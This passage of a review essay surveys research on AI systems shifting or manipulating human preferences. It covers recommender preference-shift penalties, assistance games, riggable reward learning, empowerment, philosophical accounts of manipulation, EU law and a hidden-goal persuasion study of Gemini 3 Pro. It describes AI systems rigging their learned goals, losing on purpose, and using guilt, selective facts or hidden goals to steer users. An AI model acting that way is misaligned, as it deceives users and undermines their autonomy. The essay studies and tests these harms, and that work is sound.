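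The method also requires developers to know how Bob would respond to one article if his tastes had developed as though he had seen a different one. Experiments alone can't identify such effects beyond a single step, because developers can show Bob either article but can't have him read one while his tastes develop as if he had read the other. Developers can calculate these effects in a simulation because they wrote its rules, but for real people they need a causal model, whose assumptions might be wrong.

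Leaving out the effect on preferences can also hide harm. If developers score a system as though users' trust had developed as it would have with good articles, clickbait scores higher. Carroll and colleagues find that natural-shifts reward, which they consider similar to the path-specific method, leads to recommending clickbait for this reason. Developers could treat trust like loyalty, as something a system may earn or lose, but then they would have to separate a user's trust in the app from her taste in news.

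### Predicting and penalising change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a recommender will change people before anyone uses it. Their procedure is:

1. Collect records of what past users saw and what they chose.
2. Train a model to estimate users' preferences from these records, adjusting it until the estimates predict their next choices. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
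3. Use the model to simulate people using the new recommender, updating their estimated preferences after each choice.
4. Compare the result with "safe shifts", which are changes that the developers are willing to trust.

The researchers use two safe baselines: people's initial preferences, and the preferences they would develop under random recommendations. The second is a rough substitute for an ideal in which people could look through everything available and decide for themselves. The researchers then train the recommender on the sum of three scores, which measure how well people's choices satisfy their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations.

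They tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so more profitable to serve, if their tastes moved in certain directions. In the results below, the researchers had access to the users' true preferences and to the rules by which these changed:

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
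| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty scored highest on users' current preferences, but users' eventual choices were worth nothing by the preferences they started with. Adding the penalty lowered the current-preference score by about 30% and raised the other two scores sharply. Some improvement was to be expected, since training maximised the same three scores that the researchers used to judge the result, so the size of the drop is more informative than the gains.

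The penalised recommender also scored higher when judged by users' initial preferences than by their current ones. Scoring by initial preferences risks reward lock-in. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed, and they combine several scores partly to avoid relying on any single one.

Real developers can't see people's true preferences. When the researchers used their model's estimates instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. Training on simulated people worked almost as well, with a true score of 5.61 by initial preferences. But the model overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, scoring it at 1.28 by initial preferences when the true figure was −0.08. An overestimate is worrying here because the model is meant to catch such recommenders before release.

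Random recommendations are also a doubtful guide to how people would change naturally. If half the videos on a platform were about dieting, random recommendations might make users more interested in dieting, and the developers would count that as a safe shift. But a music service that taught someone to love opera could incur a penalty even if she had always hoped to learn.

### Asking people how they want to change

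Cases like the opera lover's motivate an objection in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022), which argues that both the penalty and the path-specific method ignore whether people welcome a change. A causal diagram can show that a recommender changed someone's taste, and a model can estimate by how much, but neither shows whether she wanted the change. To find out, developers would have to learn her meta-preferences, including how she is willing to acquire new tastes. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and might welcome recipes that helped.

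Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. Asking could distinguish Bob from Diana, whose scores are identical, because Diana might consent and Bob presumably wouldn't.

But Bob's consent means less if the system wrongly predicts how a recommendation will change him. A single recommendation also usually changes very little, so he might reasonably accept each of a hundred videos that would move him 1% of the way towards a conspiracy theory, and still object to their combined effect. The system would have to ask him about the whole series, whose effects are probably harder to predict. His answer might also depend on the wording, so he might agree to "question official accounts" but refuse to "believe conspiracy theories", even if both describe the same videos.

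Some people also can't judge a change before they have gone through it. Rosa, who never went to school, might refuse a reading class she would have come to love.

Asking also creates a new incentive, because a system that may change people only with their consent can score higher by making them more willing to consent. It might first show Bob harmless stories about brave people who doubted the authorities, then ask him about conspiracy theories once he admired those people. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences in this way, and they leave open how easy it would be. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not her wish to be healthy. That stability should make manipulation harder, though an assistant that talks to her every day has many more opportunities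 to influence her than a restaurant does.

Developers could treat meta-preferences as delicate state and score the system as if those preferences had developed under a default action. The system would then gain nothing by cultivating consent. But developers would need another causal model, of how people come to want to be different. The score would also ignore good changes as well as bad ones. If a conversation with her assistant helped Alice realise that she no longer wanted to organise her life around her health, the assistant would still be scored as if she did.

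## Assisting people who are still learning what they want

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward, but the machine doesn't know what it is and has to infer it from what the person does. If Alice keeps picking the olives out of her salad, her assistant should conclude that she dislikes them and stop ordering them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes learning from people's comparisons as a special case of this, in which the person acts only to give the machine information about the reward.

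The machine's task in this approach is to discover the reward, not to choose it, so it seems to have no incentive to change what people want. But the usual version assumes that the person already knows the reward and acts on it, apart from occasional slips. Alice can't know whether she likes a new restaurant's curry until she has eaten it, perhaps several times.

### The assistive bandit

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, drop this assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem named after slot machines. Each option pays off with a fixed but unknown probability, and the player has to balance trying new options against sticking with the best one so far. In the assistive version, each round goes like this:

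1. The person asks for an option, based on what she has had before and how much she liked it.
2. The machine sees her request and provides either that option or another one.
3. She finds out how much she likes what she got, but the machine doesn't.

The aim is to keep *regret* low, which is the reward lost compared with always providing the best option.

Suppose Alice enjoys the soup 50% of the time and the curry 80% of the time. She has eaten the soup for years and now tries the curry once, with a 20% chance that it disappoints her. If she always asks for the dish with the better average so far, one bad curry means she will never ask for it again. An assistant that assumes she knows her own tastes will see her asking for soup every day and keep ordering it. On average, she then enjoys 30 fewer meals in every hundred than she could have. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and an assistant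 like these can get stuck on the worse option forever. An assistant that allowed for her inexperience would get her the curry a few more times before relying on her requests.

A person who is better at learning alone may be harder to help. Suppose Alice chooses between curry and soup by a crude rule called win-stay, lose-shift: she asks for the same dish again if she enjoyed it, and for the other if she didn't. She dislikes 20% of curries and 50% of soups, so on her own she keeps switching, and soup makes up 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%, of her meals in the long run. But an assistant can tell from each request whether she enjoyed her last meal, since she only switches from a dish she didn't like. It can therefore keep an accurate tally and settle on the curry.

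Now suppose Alice remembers every meal, asks for the dish with the better average, and experiments less and less often. Without the assistant, she ends up eating curry almost every time. But once curry's average is much higher, she will ask for it tomorrow whether or not she enjoyed it today, so the assistant learns little about individual meals from her requests. If bad luck gave soup the higher average early on, the assistant would have less evidence to correct her with.

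In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy with a trained assistant had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Across the strategies tested, the more a person's early choices revealed about the best option, the lower the regret with assistance.

The assistant also needs the right theory of how the person learns. Simulated people who usually chose the option with the best average gained 2.13 rewards from an assistant that modelled this correctly, but lost 3.95 with one that assumed they already knew what they liked. All the simulated people in these experiments followed simple rules, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true rule for a real person.

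The model also assumes that eating the curry changes Alice's beliefs about how much she likes it, but not the reward she gets from it. If curry is an acquired taste, an assistant that kept ordering it might cause Alice to like it and then treat this as a preference she already had.

### Guarantees when preferences change on their own

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the preference itself change from round to round. In each round, the person acts, the assistant responds after seeing only her action, and both receive the same reward. Unlike in the assistive bandit, the person knows her current preference when she acts, and the assistant sees the reward.

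The paper, published in July 2026, provides learning algorithms for both the person and the assistant. Its benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. Over T rounds, the algorithms fall short of this benchmark by at most an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only as √T, and halving the shortfall per round takes four times as many rounds.

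Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share higher than the 63% target unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The 63% guarantee requires the person to follow her half of the procedure, which has her change strategy rarely so that the assistant can keep up, and real people won't do this exactly.

The main limitation for influenceable preferences is that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. Alice may want soup on Monday and curry on Tuesday, but nothing the assistant does on Monday can affect what she wants on Tuesday, as it could in a DR-MDP.

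The researchers use an example to show why they need this restriction. Suppose there are ten possible preferences, the person has only nine signals, and the pair earn a reward only when the assistant identifies the preference. With hindsight, a code that ignored the rarest preference would succeed at least 90% of the time. But an opponent who chose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds could always pick one that the pair had at most a 50% chance of getting right. That is below even about 57%, which is 63% of 90%, and more practice wouldn't raise their success rate to that level.

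This is a worst case, and Alice's tastes aren't chosen to make her assistant fail. But if her tastes respond to the assistant at all, the comparison behind the guarantee becomes doubtful too. It measures the assistant against what another strategy would have earned from the same sequence of preferences, although another strategy might have led her to want different things.

### Steering what there is to learn

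A machine that learns its goal while pursuing it may be able to choose evidence that points to an easy goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Succeeding as a banker brings a reward of 10, and succeeding as a doctor brings a reward of 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can get the higher reward by asking the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer and has chosen the goal by choosing whom to ask.

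Alice's assistant could do the same without lying to her or changing her mind. Suppose it knows that she asks for salad in the morning and burgers at six, and that burgers are easier to get. If it has to serve whatever preference she states when asked, its best policy is to ask at six.

Armstrong and colleagues define two ways in which learning a reward can go wrong:

- The process is *riggable* if the machine's policy can change the reward function that it learns on average. It is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same under every policy.
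- The process is *influenceable* unless the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the machine can't alter, so that its actions merely help it find out what those facts are.

Every riggable process is influenceable, but the reverse isn't true:

| What the child expects | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | No | No |
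| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |

If a separate coin toss determines each parent's answer, each says "banker" half the time, so the child can't make that answer more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice still decides the goal.

An unriggable process can still have very bad results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that side. Before the toss, it may swap the two goals, so that it earns its reward when its opponent wins. Either way, it is rewarded for a white win half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

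Riggable learning can even make a machine accept a guaranteed loss. If the child loses one point by asking the mother, it still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Yet asking her wastes a point by the standard of either career. In another test, both parents would say "doctor", but the machine could avoid asking and remain undecided. It pursued the banker's money without asking, valuing it at half of 10, although it could predict what its parents would say.

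Their remedy resembles natural-shifts reward. The machine's goal is whatever it would have learned under some default policy, for instance if nobody had switched it on. Alice's assistant would then gain nothing by choosing when to ask, but it would also have to keep getting her soup if she had discovered her love of curry only through its help. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Developers would have to settle a great deal in advance, which is hard for people who are still making up their minds.

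### Telling noise from a change of mind

Even a system that only observes people has to interpret inconsistent answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports a study in which 404 people repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when it involved more trade-offs. People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

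The researchers then trained models to predict participants' choices. Neural networks that were each trained on one person had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if someone randomly departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, no model can predict more than 80% of their answers. But in three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew with the time since training, which constant noise wouldn't cause.

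Suppose one person answers A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B to a repeated question, and another answers A, A, A, A, B, B, B, B. Each chose A half the time. If the first person is wavering at random, a model should use all eight answers. If the second person reconsidered and changed their mind, the model should use the last four. But if the second person got tired and stopped reading carefully, the model should use the first four.

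Some participants in the study relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that developers should also ask people for their reasons. The participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions over a few days, so doctors, or the same people after several years, might show a different mix of noise and change in preferences.

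### Keeping a person's options open

Perhaps an assistant could help without working out what someone wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed increasing a person's ability to control their surroundings instead, so that they can reach whatever goal they turn out to have. The measure is called empowerment, and is based on

I(A; S′)

which is the information that a person's actions A carry about the later state of the world S′. If Alice orders each of four dishes equally often and always gets what she ordered, this is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If soup arrives whatever she orders, it is 0.

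Since this score contains no preferences, an assistant can't raise it by making Alice easier to please. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) also prove that, under certain assumptions, maximising empowerment over a long horizon guarantees a minimum average reward across many possible goals. One assumption is that people are more likely to take actions that serve their goals better. Because the guarantee applies only to the average, it doesn't protect a person with an unusual goal.

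The best evidence that the idea is useful comes from programming. Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant to write only the next stretch of predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. In tests with another language model simulating the programmer, it nearly tripled the success rate compared with ordinary training on examples. But predictability is only a stand-in for empowerment, and a particular programmer might still have wanted to write a predictable line differently.

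People don't always want more options. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her burgers, she was asking for fewer, and an assistant that maximised her empowerment would have a reason to ignore her. Recent work also tends to calculate empowerment from how people behave, not from the best use they could make of their options. By that measure, if Alice contentedly orders salad every day, her choice carries 0 bits even when all four dishes are available. An assistant could raise her score by making her less settled on salad. This follows from the formula, but the coding study didn't test for it.

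Empowering one person can also take control away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander in small grids with movable boxes. The bystander counted as disempowered if they had less control than with an assistant that acted at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities, this happened in 27% to 56% of layouts when it maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it inferred and pursued the user's goal. The 96% came from goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, whereas empowerment-maximising assistants with the same ability disempowered the bystander in only 27% of layouts. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment-maximising assistants already modelled the bystander as moving at random, and so gained less from freezing them.

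In a preliminary test, the researchers had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's control in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and they had no principled way to decide how much weight to give each person.

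## Defining manipulation and testing AI systems for it

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to avoid manipulating people but leave it to society to decide what that means. A developer who adopts the rule has to be able to apply it to particular cases. Suppose Nadia, an accountant, is thinking of retraining as a nurse and asks her AI assistant for advice. It might do any of these things:

- *An open guilt trip.* It keeps telling her how much extra work her colleagues will have if she leaves, and admits that it is trying to make her feel too guilty to go.
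- *A true but selective argument.* It lists six real drawbacks of nursing and leaves out the advantages that turned up in the same search.
- *An undisclosed default.* Its career planner has "stay in accounting" already ticked, because people tend to leave such boxes alone. It doesn't tell her the reason.
- *Flattery that helps.* Nadia is too unsure of herself to apply. It calls her ordinary application essay brilliant, so she applies, gets a place and loves the work.

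Most people would probably call the guilt trip manipulative, and many would say the same of the selective argument and the default. People will disagree about the flattery. None of the main accounts of manipulation works well for all four cases.

### Five accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. This definition covers the selective argument, the default and the flattery, as long as Nadia doesn't see through them. It doesn't cover the guilt trip, because the assistant has told her what it is doing.

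Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt others have usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. They add that someone who knows about an influence can allow for it when deciding. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies with cases in which nobody hides anything. In one, which he takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of Wilson, offers her drinks and makes no secret of why. She relapses and loses the promotion even though she knows what Adams is doing.

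Klenk also objects that this account makes manipulation depend on the victim. A salesman's trick would count as manipulation only if the buyer missed it. The obvious remedy would then be to train buyers to notice tricks, even though the salesman is at fault.

Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that hardly any real tactic does this literally. Subliminal advertising would, if it worked as people imagine, but the guilt trip doesn't, because Nadia still deliberates while she feels guilty. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which includes the guilt trip but also graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Neither version covers the selective argument, because Nadia weighs true facts and may reason from them perfectly well.

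Robert Noggle's account fits that case better. In 1996 he proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. The selective argument misdirects Nadia's attention, and the flattery gives her a false belief. The guilt trip counts as manipulation if her guilt is excessive, but philosophers disagree about whose standard should decide that. Klenk retells Anne Barnhill's example of Mike, who makes his daughter Janice feel so guilty about worrying her parents that she cancels a trip to New York. Mike sincerely thinks she *should* feel guilty, so if his own standard decides, he hasn't manipulated her.

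The default is the hardest case for Noggle. Nadia sees a ticked box and leaves it ticked, perhaps without forming any false belief or unsuitable feeling. Noggle's newer version, from 2025, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Mistakes include giving in against one's better judgement, so the definition covers what Adams did to Wilson. But if accounting suits Nadia, leaving the box ticked was not a mistake, even though the planner influenced her just as it would have if nursing had suited her better.

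Some philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. This account covers the guilt trip but not the other three cases, and most of its defenders say only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. It still leaves out the default, which doesn't pressure Nadia or trick her in any obvious way.

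Klenk's own definition is about the manipulator's attitude. Someone acts manipulatively if they

- aim for a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- disregard whether the method reveals to the person any reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that the word wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care, and he now speaks of indifference. The default is a clear case, since the designers chose it because it works and not because it shows Nadia anything about accounting. The flattery counts too. Klenk doesn't regard manipulation as wrong by definition, and suspects that it is often permissible, for example when parents steer young children.

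Taken literally, though, Klenk's definition doesn't clearly cover the selective argument. An assistant that carefully shows Nadia every good reason to stay isn't indifferent to whether she sees those reasons, even though it hides the reasons for leaving. Klenk could require concern for the reasons on both sides, but then every lawyer would be manipulating the jury, unless it matters that the jury knows lawyers argue for one side.

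| Account | Open guilt trip | Selective argument | Undisclosed default | Flattery that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Faulty beliefs or emotions | If the guilt is excessive | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Pressure | Yes | No | No | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, according to Klenk | No, taken literally | Yes | Yes |

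The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case that challenges the views that manipulation must harm its target and that it is always wrong. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her out of going back. The friend seems to have done the right thing, though an honest way of helping would have been better. On that view, manipulation always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since small amounts of it prevent a lot of social awkwardness.

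Cohen also doubts that any set of conditions defines manipulation. Barnhill suggests that in practice people may not need a definition. They can identify the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is acceptable. This is probably the best advice for a developer, who can forbid undisclosed defaults and misleading omissions without deciding what they have in common with guilt trips.

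### Legitimate and illegitimate changes in values

Most of these accounts are about how someone influences a decision. Nora Ammann's series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, is about changes in values, and argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. An elected government can be legitimate and still govern badly. Similarly, a change in someone's values can be legitimate even if the new values are no better. Legitimacy depends on how the change happened, and her preliminary account treats self-determination as important.

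Her account covers failures that a ban on manipulation would miss, such as reward lock-in. Suppose Nadia told her assistant three years ago that she cared most about a secure income, and it has suggested only well-paid accounting jobs ever since. It has served the preference she gave it without hiding anything from her or pressuring her. But if she would otherwise have discovered that she cares more about looking after people, the assistant has helped to prevent a legitimate change in her preferences.

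Self-determination is too vague to serve as a test by itself. Parfit's nobleman freely chose to restrict his older self by having his wife block any later attempt to keep his estates, and it isn't clear whether the younger or the older man should count as determining himself. Self-determination also doesn't simply mean freedom from manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so researchers would need evidence that manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

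Some people also reject the idea that basic values ought to change. They argue that our deepest values are the ones we wouldn't want to lose, so we should welcome changes only in our views about how to achieve them. Nadia's case could fit this view if she has always cared about being useful and has only found a better way to be useful. But she would then hold some deeper value about how her other aims may change, and an assistant would still need to know what that value permits.

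### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features, or axes, that definitions of manipulation tend to use, rather than offering a single definition. It also discusses how researchers could measure each one.

Researchers can use causal influence diagrams, as Farquhar and colleagues do, to check whether a system has an *incentive* to influence people. A system may never act on such an incentive, and it can also manipulate people without one. A language model learns from novels and web pages full of manipulative characters, so it might produce a guilt trip by imitation, even if nothing in its objective rewarded one. Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that applied these diagrams to language models. It is also hard to decide what the diagram should contain, since the model may not have separate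 representations of "Nadia's beliefs" and "Nadia's preferences".

They say a system has *intent* to influence someone if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness. They discuss a set of conditions from their co-author Henry Ashton: the system could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Another approach, from Zachary Kenton, checks whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. For example, testers could tell Nadia's assistant that she is immune to guilt but easily frightened. If it then stops mentioning her colleagues and starts describing nurses who went bankrupt, the assistant seems to be planning to keep her in accounting.

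This test can mislead, because a model that imitates a pushy salesman would make the same switch. Ashton's conditions are hard to check for a language model, which has no written list of what benefits it and no readable record of what it foresees. Researchers can inspect the reasoning that some models write out, but that text may omit whatever produced the answer.

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude, which is absent in many cases of algorithmic curation. We could say that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care over how their systems influence people. Dropping the intent requirement altogether would count accidents as manipulation, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of a system that does something covert and harmful once while trying out actions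 at random.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people what they noticed, but the answers are often wrong, and the question itself may prompt people to say they noticed something. A rougher measure is how well people understand the system, such as how well they can predict what it will do. By that standard, almost everything a language model does is covert, since even its developers can't fully explain it.

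Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They class an influence that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and as coercion if they don't. But Janice knew her father was guilt-tripping her, and whether or not she resented it, she could still have gone to New York. She wasn't coerced, so open guilt trips need a category of their own.

*Harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. On one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. For Nadia, this means comparing her life as an accountant with her life as a nurse, and her values may differ between the two. Penalising shifts away from a baseline avoids this comparison but relies on the baseline being good for her. If we dropped the harm requirement and treated all intentional influence as manipulation, a program that orders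 maths exercises so that pupils learn more would count as manipulative.

### Turning the concept into law

European law relies heavily on harm. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote the ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act as the European Parliament amended it in June 2023, a year before the Act became law. In that draft, all of the following had to be true:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
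2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
4. It does so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
5. The person therefore takes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
6. This causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

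The draft exempted approved therapeutic uses that people had specifically consented to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the final Act as still requiring actual or likely significant harm.

Nadia's assistant could influence her in several ways without meeting these conditions. The undisclosed default might change her decision, but a court could doubt that another year in accounting is a significant harm. The helpful flattery would be legal for the same reason. If the assistant spent a year making caring work seem pointless, until she no longer wanted to be a nurse, there might be no decision to challenge.

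Franklin and colleagues raise this last problem. The draft protected behaviour, so a system could change someone's preferences now and affect what she does much later, when the connection is hard to prove. They recommend extending the ban to systems that purposefully manipulate or distort preferences. That would close the gap, but "distort" would then need a definition that covers a bad influence on Nadia's preferences and excludes a good teacher's. Their definition of an informed decision doesn't help much, because it requires that nobody has manipulated the person. A court that used it to decide whether a technique was manipulative would be reasoning in a circle.

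Companies can set stricter rules than the law, since they can forbid attempts at manipulation that fail or do little damage. According to Akbulut and colleagues, several developers now mention harmful manipulation or related ideas in the documents they publish with their models, but there are few established methods for checking whether a model complies.

### Testing what models try and what people do

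Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, separate two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, whether or not it works. Outcome harm comes from a change in the person's beliefs or actions that is bad for them. Testing for one doesn't replace testing for the other. The neutral chatbots that shifted people's values in the study by Rahman and colleagues made no such attempt, so they would have passed a test for attempts alone.

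Several benchmarks measure only what models write. DarkBench checks for sycophancy and tricks that keep users talking, MACHIAVELLI tests for deception and power-seeking, and PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. They are cheap to run, but they involve no people, and a simulated user may not react as a real one would.

Akbulut and colleagues therefore tested Gemini 3 Pro, their own company's model, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, investment and health in each country. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, gave their view again and then had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition, investing a bonus or giving up part of the bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the petitions, funds and supplements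 were fictitious.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

- The model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
- The model had the same kind of hidden goal and no such instructions. Its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- There was no chatbot. Participants read cards that favoured one side.

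Another language model measured attempts at manipulation by searching the public policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a goal. If responses were independent, a conversation with five of them would contain at least one technique 1 − 0.912⁵ = 37% of the time even without instructions to manipulate. The true figure is probably lower, because responses that use these techniques may cluster in the same conversations. Gemini doesn't usually have a hidden goal in ordinary use, so these rates don't show how often it manipulates people there.

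To measure effects, the researchers compared each chatbot with the cards:

| Topic | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed beliefs and won signatures more often than the cards | The same, with no significant difference between the two models |
| Investment | Changed beliefs and led people to invest their bonus more often than the cards | Also beat the cards, but strengthened existing beliefs less often than the other model |
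| Health | Reversed people's initial preference more often than the cards | Strengthened existing preferences *less* often than the cards |

For public policy, therefore, more than tripling the number of manipulative responses made little or no difference to the results. Using guilt or fear was associated with a lower chance that the person would be persuaded, while disparaging other groups was associated with a higher one. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The model may also have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

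Results also differed by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US, so a company can't test a model on Americans and assume the results hold elsewhere.

The outcome measure doesn't show that anyone was manipulated, since people may have changed their minds because of good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. It is also rather coarse, because it counts a move from 55 to 45 as a reversal but not a move from 95 to 55. A comparison group that talked with a model openly arguing for its side would have made any extra effect of the hidden goal easier to see.

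The measure of attempts has a larger gap. Of the four things Nadia's assistant might do, only the guilt trip is among the eight techniques. Flattery and undisclosed defaults are missing, and so is leaving out one side of the argument, which the prompts encouraged by telling the model to advocate one view. Its absence from the list matters because selective facts may be a chatbot's most effective tool. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in which the amount of factual content in a chatbot's messages did more to persuade people than personalisation did.

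### A specification for career advice

A developer could combine the two kinds of test in a requirement for Nadia's assistant. It would permit the assistant to

- give facts for and against the change, including ones she didn't ask for;
- recommend an option when she asks, with its reasons and the best argument on the other side;
- mention feelings and obligations that are real and bear on the choice;
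- remind her of aims that she asked it to keep in view, and ask whether she still holds them;
- suggest ways to find out more, such as spending a week with a nurse;
- set a default, if it tells her why and she can easily change it.

It would forbid the assistant to

- leave out a fact it has found that would probably matter to her decision;
- encourage more guilt, fear or confidence than the facts support;
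- return to an argument after she has asked it to stop;
- time or word its advice to take advantage of a low mood;
- serve the interests of her employer or a nursing school without telling her.

To test for attempts at manipulation, the developer asks career advisers to list the ten facts that matter most in a case like Nadia's, say five for each side. The assistant then advises the same simulated user twice, after the developer tells it in one run that an accounting firm is paying for the service and in the other that a nursing school is. If it mentions five drawbacks of nursing and one advantage when the firm is paying, and one drawback and five advantages when the school is, it is choosing facts to suit the client. Human raters also check a sample of conversations for the other forbidden acts.

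To test for effects, the developer randomly assigns people who are considering a career change to use either the assistant or a balanced written guide. Suppose both groups begin with an average leaning of 50 out of 100 towards leaving their jobs. Afterwards the assistant's group averages 62 and the guide's group 55, so the assistant has moved people 7 points further. This is influence, but it may all be good advice. Both groups then see the full list of facts and an explanation of how their advice was produced. If the assistant's group drops to 57 and the other group stays at 55, then 5 of the 7 points disappeared after disclosure, which is a reason to look for manipulation. The developer repeats the survey after a year and reports the results separately for people with low confidence, because an assistant can exploit a small group without changing the overall average much.

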